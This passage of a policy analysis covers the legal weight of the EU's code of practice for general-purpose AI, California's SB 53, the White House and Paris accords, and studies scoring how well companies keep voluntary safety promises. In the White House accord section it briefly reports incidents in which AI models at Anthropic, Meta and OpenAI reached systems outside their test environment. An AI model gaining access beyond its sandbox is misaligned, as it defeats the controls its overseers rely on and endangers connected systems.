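The gap analysis gives the Code some influence over companies that rejected it. The think tank interface observes that the Code shows how the Commission will probably interpret the Act. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, concludes from those formal requests that the office expects providers to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. This slightly overstates the law, because a non-signatory must satisfy the Act's articles, not the Code's chapters. But in practice, it may have to start by explaining why it departs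 from the Code.

Lawyers have also begun to read the Code as they would a statute. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines Commitment 8, on who inside a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. It interprets the commitment using the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, the commitment's purpose, and general principles of EU law such as proportionality. It then turns the result into a checklist for providers.

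### No presumption of conformity

Following the Code does not amount to complying with the law, because only harmonised standards carry the presumption of conformity. Article 53(4) of the AI Act and the Commission's guidelines both draw this contrast, and recital 41 of the European Union's 2026 amending regulation confirms that codes "do not grant" the presumption. Commentators sometimes claim otherwise. For example, RPC's *Navigating the AI Act* (2025), a law firm's summary, tells providers that if they sign and comply with the Code they "will be deemed to comply" with the Act's duties for general-purpose models.

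The difference matters if a company and the Commission disagree. If the company had followed a harmonised standard, the Commission would have to prove a breach, but it can accept that a company followed the Code and still ask whether the company did enough. The Code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Still, the Commission would find it awkward to fine a company for following a text it had called adequate, and the company would raise this in court. No court has yet decided how much weight that argument deserves.

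The recital uses the same point to justify removing the Commission's power to approve codes and give them "general validity". According to the recital, formal approval isn't strictly necessary because codes have limited legal effect. The change entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The reasoning is a little circular, because general validity might have increased a code's legal effect, perhaps even for companies that had not signed. The Act never explained what general validity meant. The Commission never used the power on the GPAI Code, so removing it took nothing away from existing signatories.

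The amendment also made the Commission responsible for assessing a code, a task the AI Office and the AI Board previously shared. The Commission takes "utmost account" of the Board's opinion when it decides.

Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows that Articles 53(4) and 55(2) still mention providers who do not adhere to an "approved code", although nobody can now approve one by implementing act. The recital says that providers should be able to rely on codes assessed as adequate, which suggests a sensible way to read both articles. But it cites Article 54(2), which concerns the representatives that foreign providers appoint in the EU, presumably in error for Article 55(2). These drafting slips would help little if a company hoped to escape the Act, because without a code it would still have to prove compliance by other means.

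### One duty, two ways to meet it

Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate that risk. Suppose two developers are about to release models that might help people carry out cyberattacks. Developer A has signed the Code, and developer B uses its own method.

Cyber offence is on the Code's compulsory list, so Developer A has to consider it. Under Commitment 1, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, Developer A has already adopted a Safety and Security Framework that sets out how it will keep systemic risks acceptable. It then tests the model. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) says that this will often require at least state-of-the-art methods, unless the provider can conclusively rule out the risk with simpler ones. Developer A compares the results with its framework's criteria. Under Measure 4.2, as summarised in the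 Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), it must base its decision to release the model on whether the risk is acceptable. It also gives the AI Office a model report. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a speaker compares this report to the system cards that companies already publish.

The Act doesn't require developer B to have a framework, acceptance criteria or a model report in that form. Developer B could give 500 vetted security firms early access, spend two months studying how they use the model, and widen access only if it finds no serious problem. This might work better than developer A's approach, because real use can reveal abilities that tests miss. But developer B must still evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods and persuade the Commission that its approach covers the whole duty.

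| Stage | Developer A (signatory) | Developer B (own method) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the risk | Must consider cyber offence | Must show that its own list covers the possible systemic risks |
| Testing | Follows the Code's steps, normally to the state of the art | Follows its own steps, but the Act still requires state-of-the-art evaluation |
| Deciding on release | Applies the criteria in its framework | Must explain how its decision rule keeps the risk under control |
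| Informing the regulator | Submits its framework and a model report | Reports its measures, perhaps with a gap analysis |

Now suppose independent researchers discover that both models can break into well-defended networks, which neither developer had noticed. Developer A can show that it took every step in the Code, and this might reduce a fine. But the AI Office can still ask whether its tests were good enough and its criteria for acceptable risk reasonable, as it would ask developer B. Signing therefore spares developer A from having to defend its choice of steps, but helps it much less in defending how well it carried them out.

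Developer B's position is harder if its method is just normal industry practice. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judges that the safety chapter goes "far beyond current industry practices". If so, a gap analysis based on normal practice would list many gaps.

### How the disinformation code became auditable

The EU's disinformation code shows how a voluntary text can gain legal force years after companies first sign it. Facebook, Google, Twitter and Mozilla were among the first signatories in 2018. Their promises included acting against fake accounts and making political advertising more transparent, and they reported on their own performance. The Commission's 2020 review found that companies applied the code unevenly and that it lacked common indicators for comparing them.

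In June 2022, the signatories of the EU's 2018 Code of Practice on Disinformation replaced it with a much more detailed version, with 44 commitments and 128 measures. Large platforms that signed had to report every six months. The code was still voluntary, and Twitter, now X, left in May 2023. The company remained subject to the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms and search engines to assess and reduce certain risks to society. In December 2023, the European Commission opened a formal investigation into X, partly over its handling of information manipulation.

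In February 2025 the Commission and the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, endorsed the code as a code of conduct under that Act. The change took effect on 1 July. The largest platforms and search engines already had to pay for an independent audit each year, and the auditors now also check the commitments each company has made under the code. If an auditor recommends changes, the company has a month to say how it will carry them out or justify not doing so.

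A breach of the disinformation code is not, on its own, a breach of the Digital Services Act. The Commission must show that a company failed in a duty under the Act, such as the duty to reduce risks, though a broken commitment can help prove this. Fines for breaching the Act can reach 6% of annual worldwide turnover. Under a recital to the Act, an unexplained refusal to join a code may also count against a company when the Commission decides whether it broke the law. Joining a code does not create a presumption of compliance under either the Digital Services Act or the AI Act.

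Companies had time to reduce their commitments before the conversion. Google told the Commission in January 2025 that it would not add fact-checks to search results or YouTube videos, and that it would withdraw from the code's commitments on fact-checking. Other signatories also narrowed their commitments. The conversion made the remaining commitments easier to check, but there were fewer of them. This is a drawback of converting codes, although an unaudited promise that a company already intended to abandon was probably worth little.

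Article 93 of the AI Act provides a more direct way to make one company's promise binding. If the Commission is considering measures against a serious systemic risk and the provider offers commitments to address it, the Commission can make those commitments binding by decision. Breaking them is then a legal matter in itself, whether or not the provider signed the GPAI Code.

### Laws that enforce a company's own policy

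California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, penalizes companies for breaking safety policies they wrote themselves. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, protects unreleased models from theft, and uses outside evaluators.

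The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation if a developer fails to publish or follow the framework. The same penalty applies to materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, although the law protects some reasonable, good-faith statements. A developer doesn't have to sign anything to come under these rules.

Suppose a developer's framework promises that outside testers will check whether each new model can help with biological weapons. If the developer releases a model without that check, the Attorney General mainly has to compare the framework with what the developer did, and doesn't have to prove that the model was dangerous. A case under Article 55 would be harder, because the Commission would have to show that the developer's assessment as a whole was inadequate.

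The company chooses the wording of its framework, which weakens enforcement. A promise of outside tests "where appropriate" is much harder for the Attorney General to enforce. A developer can also change its framework, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It could drop the promise of an outside test shortly before releasing the model and face criticism but perhaps no penalty. SB 53 lists subjects that every framework must cover, which limits how much a developer can leave out, but it sets no common level of acceptable risk.

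The size of the penalty matters too. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of annual turnover would be $600 million for a developer with turnover of $20 billion, while the maximum for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million. The Attorney General could allege several violations, and no developer wants to be the first to lose such a case, but a $1 million penalty alone would hardly affect the timing of a major release.

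New York and Illinois have also passed laws regulating frontier AI developers. New York's RAISE Act resembles California's law and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

### When a broken promise is deceptive

Consumer-protection law can apply even if no statute mentions the code. In the United States, the FTC can act against a claim that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions, without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

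The FTC used this approach against Google in 2012. Google had told users of Apple's Safari browser that it would not place certain tracking cookies on their devices by default, and then placed them. The FTC also alleged that Google had misrepresented its compliance with the Network Advertising Initiative's industry code, which required members to disclose how they used data. Google paid $22.5 million to settle the case. The FTC could seek a penalty because Google was already under an order from an earlier privacy case. For a first deception, the agency often gets only an order to stop, with fines if the company disobeys it.

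The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive deals with codes of conduct more explicitly. Breaking a code can be misleading if the trader has told consumers that it is bound by the code, the commitment is firm and verifiable, and the breach is likely to affect what an average consumer decides to buy or do. Falsely claiming to be a signatory is unfair in all circumstances.

Some AI commitments meet these conditions better than others. A promise to use crawlers that obey robots.txt is firm and verifiable, while the Dumfries House wording on "proportionate responsibility" is probably too vague. A more serious problem is that few people choose a chatbot because of its developer's tests for biological weapons, so an authority might struggle to show that a lie about those tests affected consumers' choices. A false promise not to train on customers' private conversations would be a much easier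 case.

### Contracts, public purchasing and negligence

A customer can make a voluntary commitment binding by including it in a contract. For example, a hospital might buy access to a model on the condition that the developer follows the Code's safety chapter and reports serious incidents to the hospital within five days. If the developer breaks the condition, the hospital may be able to end the contract or claim compensation. The hospital has to show what the contract required and how the developer fell short, but it doesn't need a regulator's permission to sue.

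Something similar may happen with the EU's separate code on labelling AI-generated content. Mondaq's *The EU’s New AI Transparency Rules*, written for British businesses, says that code could become a benchmark for customers as well as regulators, and advises companies to review their supplier arrangements. But most customers have little power to negotiate with a frontier developer, so they accept its standard terms, which usually limit what it has to pay if something goes wrong. People outside the contract, such as the hospital's patients, normally can't enforce it.

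Governments have more bargaining power because they buy on a large scale, can set conditions for everyone who bids, and can exclude suppliers that refuse. In the United States, a company that knowingly makes a false claim to get federal money can owe three times the government's losses, plus penalties. A whistleblower can bring the case on the government's behalf and receive a share of the proceeds. The falsehood must be material to the government's decision to pay, so a minor departure from a code wouldn't be enough.

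Codes can also help courts decide whether a company was careless. Australia has a formal version of this for road transport. Registering an industry code creates no new legal requirements, according to the National Heavy Vehicle Regulator (NHVR), but the code can serve as evidence of what companies know, or ought to know, about a hazard and how to control it. Similarly, if someone used an AI model to injure a person, the victim could cite the GPAI Code to argue that a sensible developer would have tested for the danger. The developer could reply that it followed the Code. As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have strengthened that kind of defence for developers certified by private bodies.

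### The routes ranked

The table ranks the routes by how much pressure they are likely to put on a frontier developer. The ranking is based mainly on the size of the sanction and whether the enforcer can demand internal documents before bringing a case. The table omits the disinformation code, which applies to a different industry.

| Rank | Route | Who can enforce | Main sanction | What they must prove |
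|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI Act, with the GPAI Code as evidence | European Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | An intentional or negligent breach of the Act |
| 2 | SB 53 | California's Attorney General | Up to $1 million per violation | That the developer broke its own framework or another duty in the law |
| 3 | Public purchasing | The government as buyer, sometimes with a whistleblower | Loss of the contract; in US fraud cases, triple damages | A breach of contract, or for fraud a knowing and material falsehood |
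| 4 | Private contracts | The customer | Termination or compensation | A breach, and usually a loss |
| 5 | Deception law | FTC, state attorneys general and European consumer authorities | Orders to stop, and sometimes fines | A misleading claim that matters to consumers |
| 6 | Negligence | An injured person | Compensation | Carelessness that caused the injury |

SB 53 would rank first on ease of proof alone, at least for developers that write precise frameworks. Public purchasing could rank higher for a developer that depends heavily on government contracts, since losing them might cost far more than a fine. Negligence ranks last because it applies only after someone is hurt, and because it is hard to prove that one model caused a particular attack. But a disaster with many victims could produce claims larger than any fine in the table.

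## Who signs and who refuses

A code can gain legal force only over companies that join it or that a law already covers. A developer that refuses to sign the GPAI Code is still subject to the AI Act, so it weighs signing against the cost and risk of proving compliance its own way.

### What a company weighs

The European Commission promises signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty than they would have if they didn't sign. A signatory knows in advance which steps the regulator expects, though taking them doesn't guarantee compliance.

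It is less clear that signing brings lighter scrutiny. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training content nor joined informal talks with the office. Those omissions seem to have mattered more than whether the companies had signed. Another set, on safety and security, reportedly went to developers of some of the world's most advanced models. Most such developers have signed at least the safety chapter, so signing probably didn't spare them from requests, though it may have made the requests easier to answer.

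Signing does most for the reputation of companies that few customers know. A small European developer can tell a bank or a hospital that it has signed the same code as Google. Google gains less from the comparison, but refusing would bring it bad publicity.

Signing also creates work. Mondaq's *The AI Act Code Of Practice* explains that signatories document each model before release, keep old versions of the documents, and generally have 14 days to answer requests for relevant information. Developers of models with systemic risk take on much more. According to the European Commission's report on Commitment 8, they must assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The people responsible need staff, money, information and computing power. A large laboratory may already have most of this in place, while a smaller one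 would have to build it.

Signing also means disclosing more and accepting that the regulator may later read the text strictly. Signatories discuss how to apply the Code in a taskforce that the AI Office chairs. A German article, *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, reports that at the taskforce's July 2026 meeting, the office said data on how people use a model after release can feed into the assessment of its risks. The office also said developers could rely only in exceptional circumstances on the Code's marginal-risk clauses, which concern how much danger a model adds to what already exists. Companies that signed in 2025 may not have expected either reading, but unlike those that refused, they can at least argue with the office about such readings in the taskforce.

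An invented example shows how two developers with the same costs could decide differently. Following the Code costs each €12 million a year. Using its own method costs €8 million, plus €3 million to explain that method to the AI Office. Each thinks the yearly chance of a maximum fine is 1% if it signs and 2% if it doesn't. For a developer with worldwide turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, so the expected costs in millions are:

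- Sign: 12 + 0.01 × 300 = 15
- Stay out: 8 + 3 + 0.02 × 300 = 17

This developer signs. If the other developer has turnover of €500 million, its maximum fine is €15 million. Signing then costs it 12.15 and staying out costs it 11.3, so it refuses. In practice, many small companies did sign the GPAI Code, probably because the costly safety chapter doesn't apply to their models.

### The GPAI Code's signatories

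In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code. The best known are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The others are Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, WRITER, ServiceNow, Almawave, Domyn, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Pleias, Bria AI, Dweve, AI Studio Delta and Open Hippo. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

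The list of signatories has shrunk since 1 August 2025, when Euronews reported some 26. The large companies Euronews named, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM, are all still on it, so the change has had little effect on the Code's coverage of frontier models. The number of signatories is a poor measure of that coverage anyway. *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports more than 180 signatories on the first list for the EU's separate code on AI-generated content, but far more kinds of organisation have a reason to join that code.

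The GPAI Code covers most frontier models from American developers but few from Chinese ones. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed all of it, while xAI has signed only the part on severe risks. Meta is the main American developer that has not signed.

No Chinese developer is on the list of signatories, including Alibaba and DeepSeek. A company can stay off the list without announcing a decision, so their absence doesn't establish a collective refusal. The Act applies to any model on the EU market, so a Chinese company that offers one there has the same duties as Meta. It may still see less benefit in signing. Signing does little for the reputation of a developer with few European customers, and such a developer may doubt that the Commission could collect a fine from a company with no European office or assets. It may also be reluctant to send a foreign regulator detailed reports on its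 models' dangerous capabilities. These reasons are guesses based on the companies' circumstances, and they would apply less to a large group with substantial European business.

### Meta's refusal

Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign. In a statement reproduced by the law firm UGGC Avocats, Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, objected that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and contained measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He also predicted that the code would hold back frontier AI in Europe and the European companies that wanted to build on it.

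The Code's drafters took the opposite view of its scope. The law firm Paul, Weiss quotes them describing the Code as guidance that helps providers meet existing duties "without creating new ones". Both positions are defensible because the Act is so brief. It requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risk but doesn't mention a 20-business-day public call for outside evaluators. Meta could call that an addition, while the drafters could call it one way of doing what the Act already requires. On the narrow legal question, the drafters have the stronger argument, since a company that dislikes the call can decline to sign and meet Article 55 another way.

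Kaplan's point about uncertainty also has some force, because a company that signs may still not have done enough. But refusing seems likely to leave Meta more uncertain, since it also has to defend its own method.

Kaplan also cited a letter in which more than 40 large European businesses had asked the Commission to "stop the clock". The letter is evidence of wider unhappiness with the timetable, but it doesn't show that the Code exceeds the Act. The timing of Meta's decision also weakens his account, because the company had said in February 2025 that it wouldn't sign, five months before there was a final text. Meta may have expected the drafts to change little, or objected to any code of this kind.

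### Signing with reservations

Some signatories had similar complaints. When Google announced in July 2025 that it would sign, Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, wrote that the Act and the Code risked slowing the development and use of AI in Europe. He was particularly worried about departures from EU copyright law, steps that could delay approvals, and requirements that might expose trade secrets. xAI endorsed the safety chapter but said that other parts of the Act and the Code were harmful to innovation and that the copyright provisions were overreach. Anthropic was more welcoming. It had already published its own safety policy, so the safety chapter probably required less new work from it than from most companies.

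Google signed the Code and Meta refused, although their public statements about it differed less than their decisions. A signatory loses almost nothing by stating reservations publicly. Doing so puts its objections on record before the regulator starts interpreting the text, and the company can repeat them in the taskforce. Whether Google's reservations affect its compliance is a separate question, and its statement alone doesn't suggest that it planned to ignore any particular measure.

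xAI could sign one chapter because the Code lets providers commit to its chapters separately. This gained the Code a frontier developer for the part that deals with severe risks, at the price of losing it for copyright. If xAI would otherwise have refused everything, the arrangement increased coverage. If it would have accepted copyright rules as the price of the safety chapter's benefits, the option to split them let it off. Nobody outside the company can tell which is true, and a code with more separable parts would give every signatory the same chance to drop what it likes least.

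### Strictness against coverage

Drafters of a voluntary code can usually gain signatories by asking for less. Suppose five firms, A to E, will sign a code if its strictness is at most 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9 respectively. A simple score for each version of the code is its strictness multiplied by the number of signatories. The last two columns of the table instead multiply strictness by the signatories' share of total risk. One column assumes that firm A poses 60% of the risk and the other that firm E does, with the remaining firms posing 10% each.

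| Strictness | Firms that sign | Strictness × signatories | Strictness × risk covered, if A poses 60% | Strictness × risk covered, if E poses 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A, B, C, D, E | 10 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | B, C, D, E | 16 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| 5 | C, D, E | 15 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| 7 | D, E | 14 | 1.4 | 4.9 |
| 9 | E | 9 | 0.9 | 5.4 |

If every firm counts equally, a strictness of 4 scores highest, because it loses firm A but requires twice as much of the other four as a strictness of 2 would. If A is the most dangerous firm and poses 60% of the risk, a strictness of 2 scores highest because it keeps A. If the other firms pose equal risks, weakening the code to keep A is worthwhile only when A accounts for more than half the total risk. If E is the most dangerous firm, the drafters do best to write the strictest code, even though they lose every other firm.

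Refusals are worrying because a firm's reluctance to sign may be related to the risk it poses. A developer that tests little and guards its models poorly would have to change most under a strict code, so it has the most to gain by staying out. But reluctance can also have harmless causes, such as a small budget or a dispute about copyright, so a refusal alone is weak evidence that a company is dangerous.

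The best strictness also depends on what firms already do. If all five already operate at a strictness of 2, a code at that level adds nothing, however many sign it. If we count only the points above 2, the scores in the third column become 0, 8, 9, 10 and 7, and the best strictness rises to 7.

The example also assumes that a firm outside the code does nothing, which is roughly right for an accord with no law behind it but wrong for the GPAI Code. Meta still has to meet Articles 53 and 55, so Europe loses less by its refusal than the table implies. Drafters can therefore be stricter when a statute covers the firms that refuse to sign. Finally, the firms' limits may depend on one another. Firm C might accept a strictness of 5 only if its closest rival does too, so one refusal could lead to several.

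### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being his preferred term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Infosecurity Magazine describes a two-page document, one page of it signatures, under which companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

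- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure problems are fixed
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these

Companies must also ensure that their models don't hack into systems or gain access in unintended ways. That wording followed incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI in which models reached systems outside their test environment.

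The internal controls add the least, since frontier developers already test their own models and publish assessments, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. The auditor and the board committee could add more, but the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or set a testing method. According to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, auditors assess whether the controls "are operating as intended". Each company decides what its controls are intended to do, so a developer could pass with modest controls that work.

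There is also no penalty for breaking the accord. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism and that Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That is fair about enforcement but leaves out the outside auditor. A company that chose a good auditor could find the scrutiny uncomfortable.

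### The Paris Call

On 9 November President Macron hosted a meeting that ended with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six countries among the signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The ten companies that signed were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (Haber, 2026) also lists four non-profit organisations: LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and the French think tank Ifri.

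Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. Neither did Britain, Japan or Sierra Leone, although their leaders took part in the meeting, as did the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. The German wire report *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken* notes that no official EU representative was among the listed participants. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI*.

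The Call covers more than the White House accord. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the fullest account of it. Developers promise to tell the public about their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, to help qualified independent experts evaluate the models, and to have ways of shutting the models down. Signatories will also work on a common framework for evaluation and publish non-sensitive results in a shared public repository. Governments plan confidential channels for whistleblowers and promise to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm across borders.

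The Paris Call would have outside experts examine the models themselves, whereas auditors under the White House accord examine a company's controls. The Paris Call's shared repository would also let outsiders compare developers, while the accord's four layers include no public reporting. But the accord is more specific about who inside a company must receive bad news.

CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, complained that the Call has no means of enforcement. Stanciuc adds that it contains no shared limits on risk. CeSIA (2025) describes itself as an independent non-profit that works to prevent major AI risks, and it had backed a global appeal for governments to agree on enforceable "red lines" by the end of 2026. Its criticism is accurate, though almost any voluntary declaration would fail that standard. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) classifies the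 text as a diplomatic statement, and Libnanews found neither a timetable nor sanctions in the French communiqué. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology scholar at the University of Ottawa, said he had nothing against the contents but they would never work without regulators to follow them up.

### Why the lists differ

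The table compares the signatories of the two accords with those of the GPAI Code. It leaves out the Dumfries House Principles because it is unclear whether any company formally signed them.

| Company | GPAI Code | White House accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No |
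| xAI | Safety chapter only | Yes | No |
| Meta, Nvidia | No | Yes | No |

Meta fits the strictness example well, since it refused the detailed code with a regulator behind it and signed the short accord that nobody enforces. Google does not fit, because it accepted the GPAI Code, which is much more demanding than the Paris Call, so the Call's contents probably didn't keep it away. Microsoft is a similar puzzle. It had already accepted the GPAI Code's longer list of safety duties. Yet its chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the White House meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

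Whether a company signs an accord may depend as much on who organises it, who is invited to sign and which government the company wants to please as on the text. An American company might hesitate to sign a declaration that its government had declined. But Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI all signed the Paris Call, so any such pressure didn't stop them.

### The case for starting thin

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defended the White House accord as a first step. "The idea is that this isn't the only thing we will ever do," he told reporters. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and they accepted that turning the measures into law might later make sense. The Paris Call remains open to new signatories. A short text can get rivals to cooperate, and they can add detail once they have some experience of working together.

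To apply this argument to the strictness example, suppose all five firms sign at a strictness of 2, and the embarrassment of leaving later would be as bad for each of them as two extra points of strictness. Their limits then rise to 4, 6, 7, 9 and 11. The drafters could raise the code to 4 and keep everyone, for a score of 20, compared with the 16 they would get by starting at 4 and losing firm A.

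Starting with a weak code and tightening it later works only if firms would lose a lot by leaving and don't see the stricter terms coming. A firm that expects strict terms later may refuse to join even while they are weak. The EU's disinformation code did become much stricter after 2018, but before it gained legal force, Twitter left it and Google withdrew from its fact-checking commitments. A weak code can also delay stronger rules, because legislators may feel less urgency once companies have promised to act. Duball calls the White House accord a stopgap for federal legislation that Trump continues to oppose.

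A text with little detail is more promising if it sets dates by which someone must add to it. Developers in the White House effort have now agreed with its task force on a deadline of 31 December 2026. The Paris signatories have announced no date for their public repository, so a company could publish nothing there over the next year without missing a deadline.

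## Whether signatories keep their commitments

Anyone can check whether a company signed a code, but most of the work it promised happens out of public view. Outsiders mostly have to rely on what the company publishes and what emerges when something goes wrong, though the AI Office can demand more information.

### Turning a promise into a score

A researcher can check whether a developer has kept a promise by dividing it into yes-or-no indicators, looking for evidence on each, and counting the yeses. For example, a developer might promise to protect its model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. A thief who copied them could run the model without the developer's safeguards. One indicator would be whether the company limits access to the staff who need the weights.

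A no is harder to interpret than a yes. The company may have done nothing, or it may have done the work without publishing any sign of it. If the researcher never awards a point by mistake:

*score = share of indicators met × share of those that leave public evidence*

A company that scores 40% may have met 40% of the indicators and published evidence for all of those, or met 80% and published evidence for half of those.

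*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to eight promises that the White House secured from AI companies starting in 2023. The researchers turned the promises into 30 indicators and scored 16 companies, using only material the companies had released by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored each company on each indicator, and the whole team settled disagreements.

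The two scorers agreed 75.6% of the time, but they would have agreed about half the time if they had assigned yeses at random in the same proportions. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague wording. For example, the White House text commits companies "generally" to protecting children but does not define what would count.

The companies scored 53.3% on average. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 76.7% and Microsoft at 73.3%. Apple scored lowest at 13.3%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Average scores for individual commitments varied even more.

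| Promise | Average score | Difficulty in reading it |
|---|---|---|
| Help people identify AI-generated audio and images | 92.2% | Companies that made no such models got the points anyway; the eight that did averaged 83.9% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34.4% | Few, since a company gains by advertising such a scheme |
| Protect model weights | 17% | Too much published detail could help a thief |

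The abstract gives a score of 17% for model weights and the results section gives 22.9%, but the company scores support the 17%. Eleven companies met none of the three indicators, three met two, and the remaining two must have met one each. That makes 8 points out of a possible 48, or about 17%.

The true figure for protecting weights could be anywhere from 17% to 100%, because the companies had not promised to publish their security practices. But secrecy is only a partial excuse, since at least one company published enough to earn a point on each indicator, and others could probably have published something too.

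The scoring is generous in places. All 16 companies got a point for having a forum for sharing information, because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Only seven could show that they had a forum that shared information about risks, and only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government. Meta got its point on protecting children for working with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents child exploitation from being detected.

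### The Seoul promises and the GPAI Code

One of the promises made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 is easier to check because it had a deadline. Sixteen companies promised to publish a safety framework for their most capable models before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies joined later, and by late 2025, 12 of the 20 had published a framework.

Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored those twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The criteria go beyond what the companies had promised in Seoul, so the low scores are better evidence of thin frameworks than of broken promises. The scores also cover only what the companies wrote, and a company might ignore a detailed framework or be more careful than a thin one requires.

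No comparable public scoring of the GPAI Code's signatories appears to exist. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* states that most of the relevant providers have signed the Code and are implementing it, but gives no results for individual companies. Companies also describe their own compliance, and *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports OpenAI's account. Outside researchers would struggle to check such accounts because only the AI Office receives the full documents.

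### Would they have done it anyway?

All 16 companies in the White House study reported what their models could do. Wang and colleagues think market forces clearly encourage this, since a company that wants customers will describe its product. The point each company scored for reporting is therefore almost no evidence of whether the promise had an effect.

The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 44.6% for those that joined in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' businesses already fitted the commitments better. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the rest. Both gaps would be expected if companies sign most readily when they have little to change. But the Forum's members are large companies with staff to write reports, so some of their lead may reflect better documentation.

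Estimating the effect of a promise requires scores from before and after it, for companies that signed and companies that did not. In a hypothetical example, signatories' scores rise from 45% to 70% while other companies' scores rise from 40% to 60%. The signatories gained 25 points, but 20 of those might have come without the promise, so the estimated effect is 5 points. Even that estimate could be too high if the signatories were already improving faster before they signed. The White House study covers only signatories, at a single date, so it can't support this calculation.

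The timing of the Seoul frameworks is better evidence. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published their first frameworks in early February 2025, within about a week of the Paris summit, which is hard to explain without the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks before they made the promise, so they had less to do to keep it, though the promise may have made the frameworks more awkward to withdraw.

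Meta is the obvious company to compare with the GPAI Code's signatories, because it has the same legal duties but did not sign. If signatories tested their models more thoroughly than Meta did, the Code might be part of the reason. The evidence would be weak, however, because Meta is only one company and differs from the signatories in many other ways.

### The first requests for information

Before August 2026, the AI Office depended on companies' goodwill for much of what it knew. By May, OpenAI had offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, but four or five meetings with Anthropic had not produced an agreement on access to its Mythos model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Commission can now require access to a model for evaluation, though it still tries informal talks with providers first and reserves its formal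 powers for when those aren't enough.

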